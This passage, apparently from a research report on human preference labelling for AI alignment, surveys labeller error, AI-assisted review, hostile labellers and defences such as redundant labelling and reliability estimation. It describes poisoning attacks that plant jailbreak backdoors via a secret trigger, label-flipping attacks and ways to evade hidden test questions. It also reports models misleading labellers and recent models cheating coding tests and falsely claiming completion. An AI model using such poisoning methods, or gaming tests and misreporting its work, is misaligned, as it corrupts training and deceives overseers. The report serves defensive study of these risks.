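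Wen and colleagues told Chandna and colleagues that they had limited the information deliberately, because real evaluators often can't check everything either. Wen and colleagues' paper had not mentioned this and had presented the setup as ordinary training. Chandna and colleagues therefore seem right that the reading results are weak evidence of how often ordinary training misleads people. The human study still shows that people with little time accept more wrong answers from a model that has learned to argue well.

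A labelling project can easily reproduce the same fault if labellers lack time to read the source material. Reading 5,000 tokens carefully takes about 15 minutes, so labellers given three minutes are in much the same position as a reward model that never saw the passage. In a further test, Wen and colleagues rewarded models for correct answers instead of approval, and those models' wrong answers misled people far less often. The most direct defence is therefore to give labellers the source material and enough time to use it, or to show them only the relevant part.

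The models in these experiments were small and are now old. Bowkis and colleagues quote more recent figures from developers' own tests on impossible coding tasks. Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat the tests 45% of the time, and GPT-5.5 falsely claimed to have finished in 29% of samples. Labellers still need to check what models claim, although these figures don't measure how often people are fooled.

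### Help that raises accuracy and help that people merely follow

A developer can give labellers an AI assistant to help them check long or technical responses. If the assistant is right with probability r, a labeller's accuracy is:

$$\text{accuracy} = r\,a + (1-r)\,b$$

Here a is the labeller's accuracy when the assistant is right, and b is their accuracy when it is wrong. Suppose labellers are right 75% of the time without help, and the assistant is right 85% of the time. A labeller who always follows the assistant has a = 100% and b = 0%, so their accuracy rises to 85%. A trial would show a gain of ten points over unaided labellers, but the developer could have got the same labels from the assistant alone. If the labeller instead has a = 95% and b = 50%, their accuracy is about 88%, which is higher than either achieves alone. A trial therefore has to compare assisted labellers with the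 assistant alone as well as with unaided labellers, and separately report accuracy on the cases where the assistant was wrong.

In *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (2024), McAleese and colleagues at OpenAI compared code critiques written by a model with critiques written by human contractors. They trained the model partly on bugs that contractors had inserted into code and described. On code with naturally occurring mistakes, people preferred the model's critiques 63% of the time. The model also caught more bugs than the contractors, and it found hundreds of errors in ChatGPT training data that labellers had rated flawless.

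The model sometimes reported bugs that did not exist, which could lead a labeller to reject a correct program. Contractors working with the model caught about as many bugs as the model alone but reported fewer imaginary ones, so they contributed mainly by rejecting false alarms. The 63% figure is weaker evidence than the bug counts because it measures approval, and a critique, like an answer, can be persuasive but wrong.

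What the assistant shows labellers also affects how much they rely on it. In *Human-AI Complementarity* (2024), Bridgers and colleagues at Google DeepMind studied people who checked factual claims with AI help. People relied on the assistant too much when it showed its verdict, explanation and confidence. When it showed only search results and evidence, they still had to judge the claim themselves, and their trust matched its reliability better. Bridgers and colleagues also found that using the AI's ratings where it was confident and human ratings elsewhere worked better than using either alone.

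An experiment by Beck and colleagues, published in the *Harvard Data Science Review* in 2026, tested how people treat a bare suggestion. Each participant saw ten tables of greenhouse gas emissions, each with a figure presented as correct "according to the AI", and decided whether the figure was right. The researchers wrote the suggestions themselves so that they could control the mistakes. They scored participants on the last seven tables, four of which had wrong suggestions.

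People caught 82% of misspelt or invented figures and about 77% of figures taken from the wrong year or category, but only 31% of mistakes that they needed to understand the reporting rules to spot. Human review therefore worked worst on the mistakes that required the most knowledge, which are the ones a developer would most want it to catch.

Half of the participants had to type in the correct figure whenever they rejected a suggestion. They rejected fewer suggestions overall, accepting more wrong figures but also rejecting fewer correct ones. The paper presents the wrong acceptances as a warning, but overall accuracy was 68% for this group and 66% for the others, and the difference disappeared after adjusting for other factors. People evidently lean towards the answer that takes less work, which helps or harms accuracy depending on how often the AI is right. A developer could avoid the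 problem by requiring the same work either way, for example by asking people to click on the correct figure in the table before they accept or reject a suggestion.

Participants who were sceptical of AI were more accurate than those who liked it. But the AI in this experiment was wrong 57% of the time, which favoured people inclined to reject its suggestions, so the result doesn't show that developers should hire sceptics. Suppose a sceptic rejects 80% of wrong suggestions and 30% of correct ones, while an enthusiast rejects 60% and 15%. If four suggestions in seven are wrong, as in the experiment, the sceptic is right 76% of the time and the enthusiast 71%. If only one in ten is wrong, the sceptic is right 71% of the time and the enthusiast about 83%. Only 1,230 participants had answered the questions about their attitudes, and the researchers could not assign attitudes at random.

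Everyone in the experiment saw AI suggestions, so its results can't show whether the suggestions made people more accurate. Beck and colleagues cite earlier research in which people's mistakes were more systematic when they corrected automatic labels than when they labelled from scratch. They also warn that agreement between labellers overstates quality when everyone has seen the same suggestion.

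### The task as a mechanism

AISI treats the design of labelling tasks as mechanism design, the branch of economics that studies which rules lead people to produce a desired outcome. Economists usually worry that people will pursue their own interests, whereas AISI is concerned with labellers who may be trying their best but have limited attention, biases and less expertise than the model they are judging. It assumes that each output has a true quality that could in principle be known, even if no labeller can recognise it immediately. The developer chooses how to collect and combine judgements, and what help to give labellers, so that training rewards outputs that really are good.

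This framing is useful because it lets researchers judge a labelling task by the model trained on its labels, whereas most of the experiments above measured only the labels. A task that removes a bias labellers share may matter a great deal to the model even if average accuracy hardly changes, while a two-point gain in accuracy may make little difference. The assumption that a true quality exists fits code and factual claims much better than matters of taste.

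Much of the agenda still consists of unanswered questions. Besides confidence, time and discussion, AISI asks whether labellers would judge answers better if they could question the model, and which questions would help most. A model that has learned to persuade could presumably persuade labellers in its replies too.

Another proposal is debate, in which one copy of the model points out flaws in another's argument and a person decides who is right. According to AISI, in OpenAI's early trials, which used people in place of models, debaters could win by using ambiguous language or arguments with hard-to-find flaws. The researchers proposed cross-examination to address the ambiguity, but more recent human experiments have not used it. AISI also wants a trial of prover-estimator debate, a newer form that theorists designed to avoid some of the hidden flaws but that nobody had yet tested with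 people.

Developers also have little evidence from the people they employ. Beck and colleagues' participants had completed a median of 523 earlier tasks on Prolific, but they judged only ten tables each. Wen and colleagues hired freelancers and students. OpenAI's study of code critiques used paid contractors, but it dates from 2024. The randomised trial of time limits suggested earlier could also compare kinds of AI help among working labellers. The developer could then train a separate model on each group's labels.

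## Deliberate errors: who could make them and how few are enough

Good task design helps labellers who are trying to find the better response, but a hostile labeller may find it easily and deliberately choose the worse one. The harm this does depends on the attacker's goals, access and knowledge. Security researchers call a description of these three things a threat model.

An attacker may want to make the model worse in general, to shift its views, or to make it misbehave only in rare circumstances. Some attackers can change only their own labels, while others can also write prompts or change other people's labels. They may know only the instructions, or they may also know which items are tests, what else is in the dataset and how the developer will train on it.

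### From exaggeration to intrusion

The mildest form of hostile labelling is exaggeration. Suppose ten labellers score how readily a model should refuse risky requests, from 0 to 10, and the developer takes the average. One of them thinks 6 is right and expects the other nine to average 4. If she scores 6, the average will be 4.2, but if she scores 10, it will be 4.6, which is closer to what she wants. She would give 6 if hers were the only score, unlike a labeller who honestly believes 10 is right. Preference labels have no scale, so there she would exaggerate by choosing refusals even in pairs where she thinks the other response is better.

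Such a labeller may not see herself as hostile, since she believes she is correcting other people's bias. She is also hard to identify, because a colleague who sincerely wants the model to refuse nearly everything would give the same labels.

A lone saboteur would give the wrong label whatever other labellers did. The harm he can do depends partly on his share of the data. About 20 people produced 80% of Anthropic's early data, an average of about 4% each. In a workforce of 1,000 people who all do the same amount, each supplies 0.1%.

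A saboteur who reverses every label achieves little. If 90% of honest labels favour response A and he supplies 5% of all labels, he lowers the share favouring A only to 86% and narrows the reward gap between the two responses from 2.2 to 1.8. He would also fail nearly every hidden test question.

Someone who mislabels only a few items is much harder to notice. In the earlier example, a careful labeller matched an expert 65% of the time. If that labeller reversed 5% of his labels, the figure would fall to 63.5%, and an audit would need about 11,000 items to detect the difference with the same 5% risks. The audit could be smaller if the items were clearer, but a self-consistency check wouldn't help.

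A colluding group can supply a larger share of the labels than one labeller can. When its members judge the same item, their agreement looks like reliability, and they can tell one another which items are tests. One person who controls several accounts has the same advantages.

An insider at a vendor, or an intruder in its systems, could introduce deliberate errors without being a labeller. Either might be able to change labels after reviewers have approved them, or cause a systematic error by altering the instructions that hundreds of honest labellers follow.

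### A hidden fault in a model that looks safe

Rando and Tramèr (2023), in *Universal Jailbreak Backdoors from Poisoned Human Feedback*, gave an early estimate of how many deliberate errors an attacker needs. They tested whether a labeller could plant a backdoor, a hidden fault that makes a model comply with harmful requests only when the prompt contains a secret signal.

They used the part of Anthropic's public dataset that concerns harmlessness, about 42,500 comparisons. In Anthropic's project the same person wrote the prompt and chose between the responses, so the simulated attacker could do both. The researchers altered a share of the comparisons, a technique known as poisoning, and trained Llama 2 models of 7 billion and 13 billion parameters on the result. They then measured how often the reward model scored the safer response higher, on ordinary test items and on the same items with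 the signal added:

| Share poisoned | 7B, ordinary items | 7B, targeted items | 13B, ordinary items | 13B, targeted items |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 73.1% | 73.3% | 76.6% | 76.3% |
| 0.5% | 74.5% | 42.5% | 75.0% | 45.1% |
| 1% | 74.6% | 42.3% | 75.8% | 42.0% |
| 5% | 74.4% | 28.2% | 77.0% | 28.7% |
| 10% | 74.1% | 27.2% | 75.2% | 28.4% |

Poisoning 0.5% of the data, or 212 comparisons, lowered accuracy on the targeted items from about 75% to 44%, averaged over the two sizes. Below 50%, the reward model scores the harmful response above the safe one more often than the reverse.

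So few labels are enough because no correct label contradicts them. If 212 wrong labels were scattered over ordinary items, thousands of correct labels on similar items would outweigh them. But only the attacker's items contained the signal, so every label on an item with the signal was wrong. In terms of the earlier formula, the flip rate was 0.5% for the whole dataset and 100% for items with the signal.

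Accuracy on ordinary items stayed within two percentage points of its starting value, even with 10% of the data poisoned. A developer who tested the reward model in the normal way would have seen nothing wrong. Looking for harmful prompts in the training data wouldn't have exposed the attack either, because a dataset for harmlessness training is supposed to contain them.

The finished model was harder to corrupt. Rando and Tramèr used the poisoned reward models to train the main model, then compared its responses to 224 test prompts with and without the signal. The backdoor appeared only once they had poisoned about 5% of the data, and was stronger at 10%. The model's responses to ordinary prompts remained as harmless as before.

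The attacker cannot choose or label the responses that the main model writes during this last stage. The main model also has to produce a harmful response before the reward model can reward it, which rarely happens when little of the data is poisoned. Rando and Tramèr suggest that RLHF may also resist deliberate errors because it already has to cope with a lot of disagreement between labellers.

The threshold was sometimes lower than 5%. Poisoning 3% was enough when the last stage ran for two passes over the data instead of one, though the backdoor was weaker than at 5%. It was also enough when the attack targeted a single harmful topic, but the backdoor then carried over poorly to other topics. Model size made no clear difference, but the models tested had 7 billion and 13 billion parameters, which are too close together to show much about today's largest models.

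Rando and Tramèr think that 5% is probably impractical for a real attacker, but that depends on the project. In their dataset, 5% is about 2,100 comparisons, roughly two weeks' work for someone who labels 1,000 items a week. One of the most productive workers on Anthropic's early project could have labelled close to 5% of the data alone. Meta's collection for Llama 2 had more than 1.4 million comparisons, so 5% would be at least 70,000, or six weeks' work for about 12 people at the same rate.

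The experiment also favoured the attacker in some respects. It assumed that nobody checked the labels and that the developer reused the labellers' prompts in the last stage of training. The responses in the dataset came from Anthropic's models instead of the ones under attack, and a project that kept collecting new data from its own model might get a different result.

### Attackers who can change only labels

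Many labellers receive prompts and responses that someone else has chosen. *Cost-Minimized Label-Flipping Poisoning Attack to LLM Alignment* (Kusaka, Saito and colleagues, 2025) studies an attacker in that position who can only reverse preference labels. The researchers took an existing attack that makes a model's answers longer, set it to flip 5% of the labels, and looked for a smaller set of flips that would have the same effect. They tested three models with up to 13 billion parameters, trained with DPO.

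The attacker could reduce the number of flipped labels more on larger datasets. On Anthropic's 160,800 comparisons, the attacker could flip 20% to 30% fewer labels, which lowered the share of labels flipped to between 3.5% and 4%. The reduction was 8% to 13% on a dataset of about 74,000 comparisons, and there was none on a dataset of 3,820. A reward model condenses all the labels into a limited number of internal quantities. When there are many more comparisons than internal quantities, many different sets of flips lead to the same reward model, and the attacker can look for the smallest set.

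On the largest dataset, though, the attack with fewer flips was also weaker. With the full 5% of labels flipped, the smallest model's answers became 55% longer than those of a model trained on the original labels. With 30% fewer flips, they became only 27% longer. The 7-billion-parameter model kept more of the effect, at 87% longer instead of 108%, but these averages have wide margins of error. The attack may therefore have needed fewer flips partly because it had a smaller effect.

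Yang, Xu and Lai (2026), in *Efficient Preference Poisoning Attack on Offline RLHF*, asked how many flips an attacker must make at the very least. Suppose the model already behaved as the attacker wants. Training on the honest labels would pull it away from that behaviour, and the flipped labels have to cancel the pull. In a simplified form of DPO, one flip can cancel only a limited amount, so the number of flips k must satisfy:

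$$k \ge \frac{\lVert g \rVert}{2\beta}$$

Here ‖g‖ is the strength of the pull and β is a DPO setting that determines how strongly each label acts on the model. With β = 0.1 and a pull of 100, the attacker needs at least 500 flips. A target further from honest behaviour generally means a stronger pull and therefore more flips. The pull is a sum over the whole dataset, so collecting twice as many honest labels of the same kind roughly doubles the minimum number of flips. On this account, an attacker needs to flip a certain share of the labels rather than a fixed number.

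An attack may fail even with a number of flips that would otherwise be enough, because the attacker can only use comparisons already in the dataset. Yang and colleagues derive conditions under which no attack of a given size can succeed. Roughly, the conditions hold when each comparison has a small effect and different comparisons push the model in different directions.

The researchers also tested two attack methods on real preference data, with 7 flips among 50 comparisons (14%) and 10 among 401 (2.5%). The methods could recover suitable flips, but the researchers had built each target from flips they had picked beforehand, so a solution was certain to exist. These percentages are therefore not estimates of how many flips a real attacker would need.

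Attackers can also add new comparisons instead of flipping old ones. In 2025 work cited by Yang and colleagues, Nika and colleagues found that the number of added comparisons has to grow in proportion to the size of the original dataset.

### Why the estimates differ

| Work | Trained with | Attacker's aim | Attacker controls | Wrong labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rando and Tramèr | Reward model only | Hidden fault | Prompts and labels | 0.5% was enough |
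| Rando and Tramèr | Full RLHF | Hidden fault | Prompts and labels | About 5%, or 3% in easier conditions |
| Kusaka and colleagues | DPO | Longer answers | Labels only | 3.5% to 4.6% had a clear effect |
| Yang and colleagues | Simplified DPO | Any chosen behaviour | Labels only | Minimum depends on the aim and the dataset |

These figures measure different things. Rando and Tramèr found the 5% threshold for full RLHF by trying several rates. Kusaka and colleagues chose to start from 5%, and a smaller share might also have lengthened the answers a little.

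An attacker's control depends on the training method and stage. In RLHF, the reward model learns directly from the labels, and the main model learns from the reward model. DPO has no separate reward model, which might make it easier to attack, but nobody in these studies ran the same attack on both methods. According to Rando and Tramèr, Wan and colleagues needed only around 100 poisoned examples to corrupt a model trained on written demonstrations, though for a much narrower purpose. When Rando and Tramèr trained only on poisoned demonstrations, the backdoor did not spread to new prompts and topics.

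The attacker's aim probably matters more. Honest labels don't counteract a fault that stays hidden until a rare signal appears. To cause a general change, such as longer answers or different politics, the attacker's labels have to outweigh honest ones on the same kind of item. Control over prompts therefore helps the attacker, who can use it to create a kind of item that nobody else labels.

Attackers also differ in what they know. Kusaka and colleagues assume that the attacker can see the whole labelled dataset before deciding which labels to flip. An ordinary labeller sees only their own items, so the reduction in flips reported in that study applies more naturally to an insider, or to someone who has stolen a copy of the dataset and also has some way to change the labels.

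### Groups that recognise hidden test questions

Hidden test questions cost money to write, so developers reuse a limited number of them. Checco, Bates and Demartini (2018) showed in *All That Glitters Is Gold* that workers can exploit this reuse by pooling what they have seen. Shared software can then estimate which questions are tests, even though no single worker could tell.

The same researchers calculated in *Adversarial Attacks on Crowdsourcing Quality Control* (2020) that, in a job with 2,000 ordinary tasks and 100 test questions, the software would recognise a test question more than 99.9% of the time after 50 workers had used it. A hundred is also the upper end of what Liu, Cai and colleagues suggest for preference labels, so a set of that size may not stay secret for long if enough labellers cooperate.

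They then simulated the attack on records from two real jobs in which people had classified political texts. They assumed the worst case, that every worker took part and answered carefully only where the software flagged a likely test. In the first job, under most of the settings they tried, workers could finish in about a fifth of the original time once the software had enough data. In the second, workers could finish in about half the time. Average accuracy on the test questions stayed above the 70% pass mark in both jobs, so the developer would have accepted a dataset made up largely of guesses.

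A small group would gain much less. Checco and colleagues estimate that if only 10% of workers took part, the group would save almost no time, because it would not see enough of the test questions to recognise them until late in the job.

Real workers behaved better than the simulated ones. The researchers had 244 people from 46 countries decide whether product reviews mentioned a problem with size or fit. Each page had five questions, one of which was a test. Some people worked without help, some had a tool that flagged every test correctly, and some had a tool that was often wrong or unsure.

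People with the accurate tool spent longer on the flagged questions but about the same time overall. Their average accuracy per page was 87.3%, compared with 79.4% without the tool, and they did not neglect the other questions. After the first three pages, their accuracy on ordinary questions was 92.3%, compared with 63.6% without the tool. That difference is surprisingly large, and it may partly reflect who kept going, since not everyone answered all the questions. The unreliable tool made no clear difference to speed or accuracy.

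Checco and colleagues suggest that people worked better because they were less anxious about a hidden test. A crowd worker who fails one test can lose pay and future jobs. The researchers present a tool for detecting these tests partly as a way for workers to regain some power over the companies that monitor them.

The researchers supplied the tool openly as part of the task, so the experiment does not show what workers would do with one of their own. They left the question of whether people would choose to use one for later work. Their participants also had no reason to want wrong answers in the dataset. A hostile labeller who used the same tool to recognise the tests could answer them all correctly and falsify other items. The developer would then see an excellent score that is evidence only about the test items.

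### The Mercor breach and the record of real cases

In March 2026, intruders broke into the systems of Mercor, the vendor whose customers include OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta. Nolan (2026), in *Mercor, a $10 billion AI startup that works with companies including OpenAI*, reports that a hacking group called TeamPCP had planted malicious code in LiteLLM, a free software library that many companies use to connect their programs to AI models. The code collected passwords and other credentials. Mercor confirmed that it was "one of thousands of companies" affected and said that outside specialists were investigating.

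A second group, Lapsus$, claimed to have taken up to four terabytes of Mercor's data, including source code and database records. It published samples that appeared to include internal messages and videos of contractors talking to Mercor's AI systems. Mercor had not confirmed whether the material was genuine or how much there was, according to Biometric Update's *AI company's breached biometrics, ID document images make deepfake fraud easier*.

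Customers worried mainly about trade secrets. Meta suspended its work with Mercor, and OpenAI and Anthropic began investigations, according to The Next Web's *Meta freezes AI data work after breach puts training secrets at risk* (2026). The article describes concern that the thieves had learned how developers train their models. Contractors sued over the possible loss of personal details such as Social Security numbers, according to Futurism's *Companies Just Learned a Brutal Lesson About Training AI*. In *Data Hacks and the US-China AI Race*, Kannegieter reports an alleged asking price of $1 million for the stolen data, but says it was unclear how much of the data was labelled.

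These accounts, from the first weeks after the breach, describe theft and exposure. None mentions altered labels or establishes whether the intruders could have altered any. People who want to sell data or extort its owner have little reason to change it. Still, the breach shows that an outsider can reach a vendor's systems through software the vendor did not write, without applying to be a labeller.

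Neither the poisoning studies nor the reports on Mercor describe a real case in which someone deliberately corrupted alignment labels. The attacks on preference data in those studies were all simulations or calculations. The lack of real cases may mean that few people have both the access and the wish to corrupt labels, since most labellers do the work to earn money.

However, the lack of known cases is weaker evidence than it would be for a more visible crime. A backdoor can leave ordinary accuracy unchanged, and a deliberate error can pass for an honest mistake. A vendor that discovered sabotage would also have commercial reasons to keep quiet.

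Former contractors say that banned workers returned to Scale AI's programme for Google, which suggests that a vendor's controls can fail. Someone who wanted to change a model could have got in the same way, but would have taken care to submit work that looked good.

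## Limiting the influence of hostile labellers

A developer may never identify hostile labellers, because someone who passes every test question and falsifies only a few chosen items looks like an honest labeller. The developer can still limit how much any one person or group can change the model.

### Several labels for each item

The simplest defence is to ask several people about each item and keep the majority answer. Hettiachchi, Kostakos and Goncalves (2021), in *A Survey on Task Assignment in Crowdsourcing*, call this approach naive but widely used. If each of three labellers independently errs with probability e, the chance that the majority is wrong is:

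$$P(\text{majority wrong}) = 3e^2(1-e) + e^3$$

With e = 0.25, the majority is wrong 15.6% of the time. With five labellers, the figure falls to 10.4%.

The same formula gives the share of items that a hostile group controls. Suppose 5% of labellers are hostile and coordinate their answers, honest labellers are always right, and software assigns three labellers to each item at random. Hostile labellers then form the majority on about 0.7% of items, whereas they would control 5% if each item had only one label.

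Honest labellers make mistakes, so a hostile labeller needs only one mistaken colleague to win the vote. If honest labellers are wrong 25% of the time and hostile ones always give the wrong answer, the majority is wrong on 20.0% of items. The attack accounts for 4.4 percentage points of this, about six times the increase calculated on the assumption that honest labellers make no mistakes.

Random assignment matters as much as the number of labels. If hostile labellers could choose their items, they could put exactly two people on each target. With the same 5% of labels, they would control 7.5% of items, ten times as many as under random assignment.

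Labelling each pair several times is expensive, though. With 30,000 labels, a developer can label 30,000 pairs once or 10,000 pairs three times. A developer worried only about random errors may well prefer more pairs, because a reward model already averages across similar pairs. One compromise is to buy extra labels only where a false one would do serious harm, such as on requests for dangerous information.

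### Separating prompt writers from judges

Majority voting can fail completely if the attacker also writes the prompts. In the backdoor experiment described earlier, nobody else judged the items that contained the attacker's secret signal, so there were no honest votes to count.

Adding two randomly chosen labellers helps, but not as much as taking the vote away from the person who wrote the prompt. Suppose a hostile labeller writes 300 prompts containing the signal, 5% of the other labellers are in on the plan, and honest labellers are always right:

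| Who judges the 300 prompts | Expected wrong labels |
|---|---|
| The writer alone | 300 |
| The writer and two others | 29 |
| Three others | 2 |

An attacker who votes on their own prompts needs only one accomplice for a majority. If three other labellers choose the label instead, about 298 of the labels favour the safe response even though the signal is present, so the attacker's prompts train the reward model to ignore the signal. If honest labellers were wrong 25% of the time, about 60 labels would be wrong, but the other 240 would still outweigh them.

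When the roles are separated, judges have to guess what the writer of a prompt meant, and they could easily misread a request like the one about board games. The developer could ask writers to add a note explaining what they wanted, but a hostile writer could use the note to mislead the judges or to signal to accomplices.

This defence follows from how the attack works, but the backdoor study did not test it. It also does not protect written demonstrations, where the labeller writes the answer, so those need an independent reviewer.

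### Estimating how reliable each labeller is

Majority voting gives careless and careful labellers equal weight. Dawid and Skene (1979), in *Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Observer Error-Rates Using the EM Algorithm*, showed how to estimate each person's error rate without knowing any correct answers. They developed the method for patient records.

The method works in a loop:

1. Guess the correct answers, usually by majority vote.
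2. Estimate each labeller's error rate by comparing their answers with the guesses.
3. Guess the answers again, giving more weight to labellers with low error rates.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the estimates stop changing.

Suppose five labellers each judge the same six pairs:

| Pair | Mia | Noor | Otto | Pia | Raj | Majority |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A | A | B | A | A | A |
| 2 | A | A | A | B | A | A |
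| 3 | B | B | B | B | A | B |
| 4 | B | B | A | A | B | B |
| 5 | A | A | A | B | B | A |
| 6 | B | B | A | A | A | A |

Mia and Noor each differ from the majority once, so their first estimated error rate is 1/6, or 17%. Otto and Raj each differ twice (33%), and Pia differs three times (50%).

An error rate of 1/6 means that Mia is right five times for every time she is wrong, so her vote multiplies the odds of her answer by 5. Noor's does the same. Otto's and Raj's votes multiply the odds by 2, and Pia's has no effect. If A and B are equally common overall, the odds that B is correct on pair 6 are:

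$$\frac{5 \times 5}{2 \times 1 \times 2} = 6.25$$

That is a probability of 86%, so B now wins the pair despite losing the vote. In the next round, the method counts pair 6 as 86% B and 14% A, and treats the other pairs the same way. Mia's and Noor's estimated error rates fall to 5%, while Otto's and Raj's rise to 48% and Pia's rises to 64%. The probability of B on pair 6 then rises to 99.8%.

Six pairs are too few to justify that much certainty, and real projects need many more labels per person. The example also gives each labeller a single error rate, whereas the full method estimates a separate rate for each possible correct answer. It can therefore detect a labeller who often calls safe responses unsafe but rarely calls unsafe responses safe.

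### How a coordinated group captures the estimates

The calculation would be the same if Mia and Noor were hostile. They could vote with the majority on the first five pairs to earn a low error rate, then agree on a false answer to the sixth. Two hostile labellers would then outvote three honest ones, which they could not do in a plain majority vote. The method assumes that labellers make mistakes independently, so it treats Mia and Noor's agreement as evidence that both are right.

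*Identifying Unreliable and Adversarial Workers in Crowdsourced Labeling Tasks* (Jagabathula, Subramanian and Venkataraman, 2017) proves that four hostile labellers can make majority voting get every item wrong, even if honest labellers are always right. This happens when each item gets at most three honest labels and all four hostile labellers give the wrong answer on every item. The Dawid-Skene method also gets every item wrong if it starts from the majority. Four people could do this in a workforce of thousands if the software let them label everything. Assigning a fixed number of labellers to each item at random prevents it.

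The method does fairly well against less clever sabotage. *Confident in the Crowd* (2021) added up to 40 adversaries to a pool of 40 ordinary workers and five experts. Two probabilistic methods kept their accuracy until about 35% of the pool was hostile, although their results varied more from run to run. A weighted majority vote did worst, falling below a plain majority vote when about 30% of the pool was hostile. *RobustFed* (2021) cites an earlier comparison that also found probabilistic methods, along with neural networks, generally more robust to manipulation on tasks with two possible answers.

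One reason may be that a labeller who is nearly always wrong is useful, because once the method has estimated an error rate of 90%, it can reverse that person's answers. Reversing the answers doesn't help with a saboteur who is honest most of the time.

Kleindessner and Awasthi, in *Crowdsourcing with Arbitrary Adversaries*, drop the assumption that all workers make mistakes independently. They allow almost half of the workers to collude perfectly and choose which tasks to get wrong. The remaining workers must still make independent mistakes at a constant rate, as in the simple model.

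### When most labellers are hostile

All of these methods need honest labellers to outnumber hostile ones, at least roughly. *Avoiding Imposters and Delinquents* (Steinhardt, Valiant and Charikar, 2016) removes this requirement by adding a few judgements from the developer.

In their setting, labellers rate items that other people have made, such as written demonstrations, on a scale from 0 to 1. The developer wants to find the best share b of the items, for example the best half. The method rests on these assumptions:

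- A share a of labellers is reliable. The developer has an idea of how large this share is but doesn't know who belongs to it.
- Reliable labellers make mistakes independently of one another.
- On average, they put the items in roughly the same order as the developer would. Some may be stricter than others.
- Software assigns items to labellers at random.
- The developer rates a small random sample itself, after the labellers have finished.

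Hostile labellers may do anything, including collude with full knowledge of how reliable labellers behave.

The central idea is to sort labellers into groups whose members agree with each other. Reliable labellers share a ranking, so they should form one large group. If 30% of labellers are reliable, there can be at most three separate groups of that size. The developer then compares each group's favourite items with the developer's own ratings and picks the group that matches best.

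Suppose the developer checks 30 favourites from each group, and 80% of the reliable group's favourites are good but only 50% of a hostile group's are. The hostile group then has about a 1% chance of doing at least as well in the check. The number of large groups doesn't depend on the number of labellers, so a workforce ten times larger doesn't need more audits.

The developer's own ratings are essential if fewer than half the labellers are reliable. A hostile group could copy the reliable group's pattern of ratings but apply it to the wrong items. Both groups would look equally consistent, and only someone who knew the quality of a few items could tell which group was reliable.

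In practice, two labellers rarely rate the same items, so the software can't compare their ratings directly. Instead, it estimates a list of favourite items for each labeller that fits the available ratings, while limiting how much the lists can vary overall. Mathematically, it fills in a large table under a limit that favours tables with few independent patterns. Reliable labellers share a ranking, so their lists fit easily within this limit.

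Each list also has a maximum length. Without this limit, a spammer who gave top marks to half the items would have more influence than an honest labeller who gave them to a tenth. Finally, the software scores every list against the developer's ratings and chooses the items by averaging the best-scoring fraction *a* of the lists.

### What the guarantee costs

Steinhardt and colleagues prove that, with 99% probability, the chosen items are on average at most ε worse than the true best ones. If there are as many items as labellers, and leaving out constant factors, the following numbers of ratings are enough:

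$$\text{ratings per labeller} \approx \frac{1}{b\,a^3\,\varepsilon^4} \qquad\qquad \text{developer's ratings} \approx \frac{\log\big(1/(a\,b\,\varepsilon)\big)}{b\,\varepsilon^2}$$

Because of the cube, each labeller has to provide 27 times as many ratings (0.9³/0.3³) if only 30% of labellers are reliable instead of 90%. The developer's own work grows much more slowly. With b = 0.5 and ε = 0.1, it rises by about a third, from roughly 620 ratings to 840.

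With the same values, the formula requires about 27,000 ratings per labeller when 90% of labellers are reliable and 740,000 when 30% are. At 1,000 ratings a week, 740,000 would take about 14 years. These figures leave out constants that could raise or lower them, but the formula is clearly not a practical plan. Steinhardt and colleagues say the number of ratings it requires per labeller is probably higher than necessary. If the lower number they hope for is correct, about 400 ratings per labeller would be enough when 30% are reliable, again leaving out constants. They prove that the method works but do not test it on real labellers.

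A guarantee about average quality can also allow a small, targeted attack. If the developer selects 10,000 demonstrations with ε = 0.1, up to 1,000 of them could be worthless without violating the guarantee. In earlier work, about 100 poisoned demonstrations were enough to corrupt a model for a narrow purpose. Setting ε to 0.01 would reduce the maximum to 100, but multiply the ratings per labeller by 10,000.

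The method can also discard honest labellers who disagree with the developer. Suppose 40% of labellers prefer cautious medical advice and another 40% prefer direct answers. Both groups are sincere and consistent, but the method keeps the one that agrees with the developer and discards the other as if it were hostile. This is a drawback when the developer wants to learn what people prefer, and a pass mark shares it. Shared mistakes can also break the assumption that reliable labellers rank items as the developer would, for example if they all overrate confident answers.

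### Penalising labellers who conflict with others

Jagabathula and colleagues look for labellers whose answers are unusual, without using any trusted judgements. When labellers disagree about whether an item's answer is A or B, their first method splits one penalty point equally among those who chose A and another among those who chose B. In a vote of four to one, the labeller in the minority gets a whole point and the others get a quarter each. A labeller's score is their average penalty.

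In the earlier table, Mia and Noor score 0.32, Otto and Raj 0.44, and Pia 0.47. The method therefore relies on the same two people as Dawid and Skene's does, and two patient conspirators could exploit it in the same way.

A large hostile group could also make its members look better than honest labellers by splitting each penalty among themselves. Suppose five attackers each label the same 500 items wrongly, and each item also gets three correct labels. Each attacker gets a fifth of a penalty point per item, while each honest labeller gets a third.

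The second method prevents this by giving each whole penalty to one person on each side and spreading the penalties as evenly as possible. The five attackers then share 500 points, or 100 each. If 150 honest labellers gave the other 1,500 labels, they would have about three points each. For each item, the method picks the answer whose penalty went to the person with fewer points, which here is the honest labellers' answer.

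No voting rule can prevent all damage. If one honest labeller judges a set of items and one hostile labeller gives the opposite answer on each, the labels alone don't show who is honest. Jagabathula and colleagues extend this argument to larger groups and show that the damage depends on how the developer distributes the work. If three honest people label all 600 Finnish items, three hostile labellers who judge the same items could, in the worst case, make any rule that relies only on the labels get at least 300 wrong. When the developer spreads the Finnish items over more people, three attackers can't imitate everyone who knows the answers. The developer can also audit a few items to get information that the attackers don't control.

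The researchers tested their methods on five real crowdsourcing datasets, including judgements of whether documents were relevant and whether tweets were positive. Removing up to ten workers improved accuracy by 9.8% on average across six ways of combining labels. This is good evidence that removing unusual labellers can help, but weaker evidence that it protects against sabotage, because nobody knows whether the removed workers were hostile. In three of the datasets, between 9% and 30% of workers gave the same answer to everything, which looks more like laziness than sabotage.

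A rule that removes everyone who always answers "safe" would also remove honest labellers who happened to receive only safe items. The penalty methods avoid this because they don't penalise a labeller whom nobody contradicts. But they treat the majority opinion as correct on subjective questions, so they penalise labellers who sincerely disagree with the majority.

### Training methods that resist flipped labels

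A developer with only one label per pair can't compare labellers on the same item, but it can change how the model learns from the labels. *Robust Direct Preference Optimization under Preference Label-Flip Attacks* presents a method that reduces the influence of the pairs on which a false label would matter most.

In the simplified form of DPO that they study, flipping a label changes that pair's contribution to training by a fixed amount:

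$$s = \beta\,\lVert v \rVert$$

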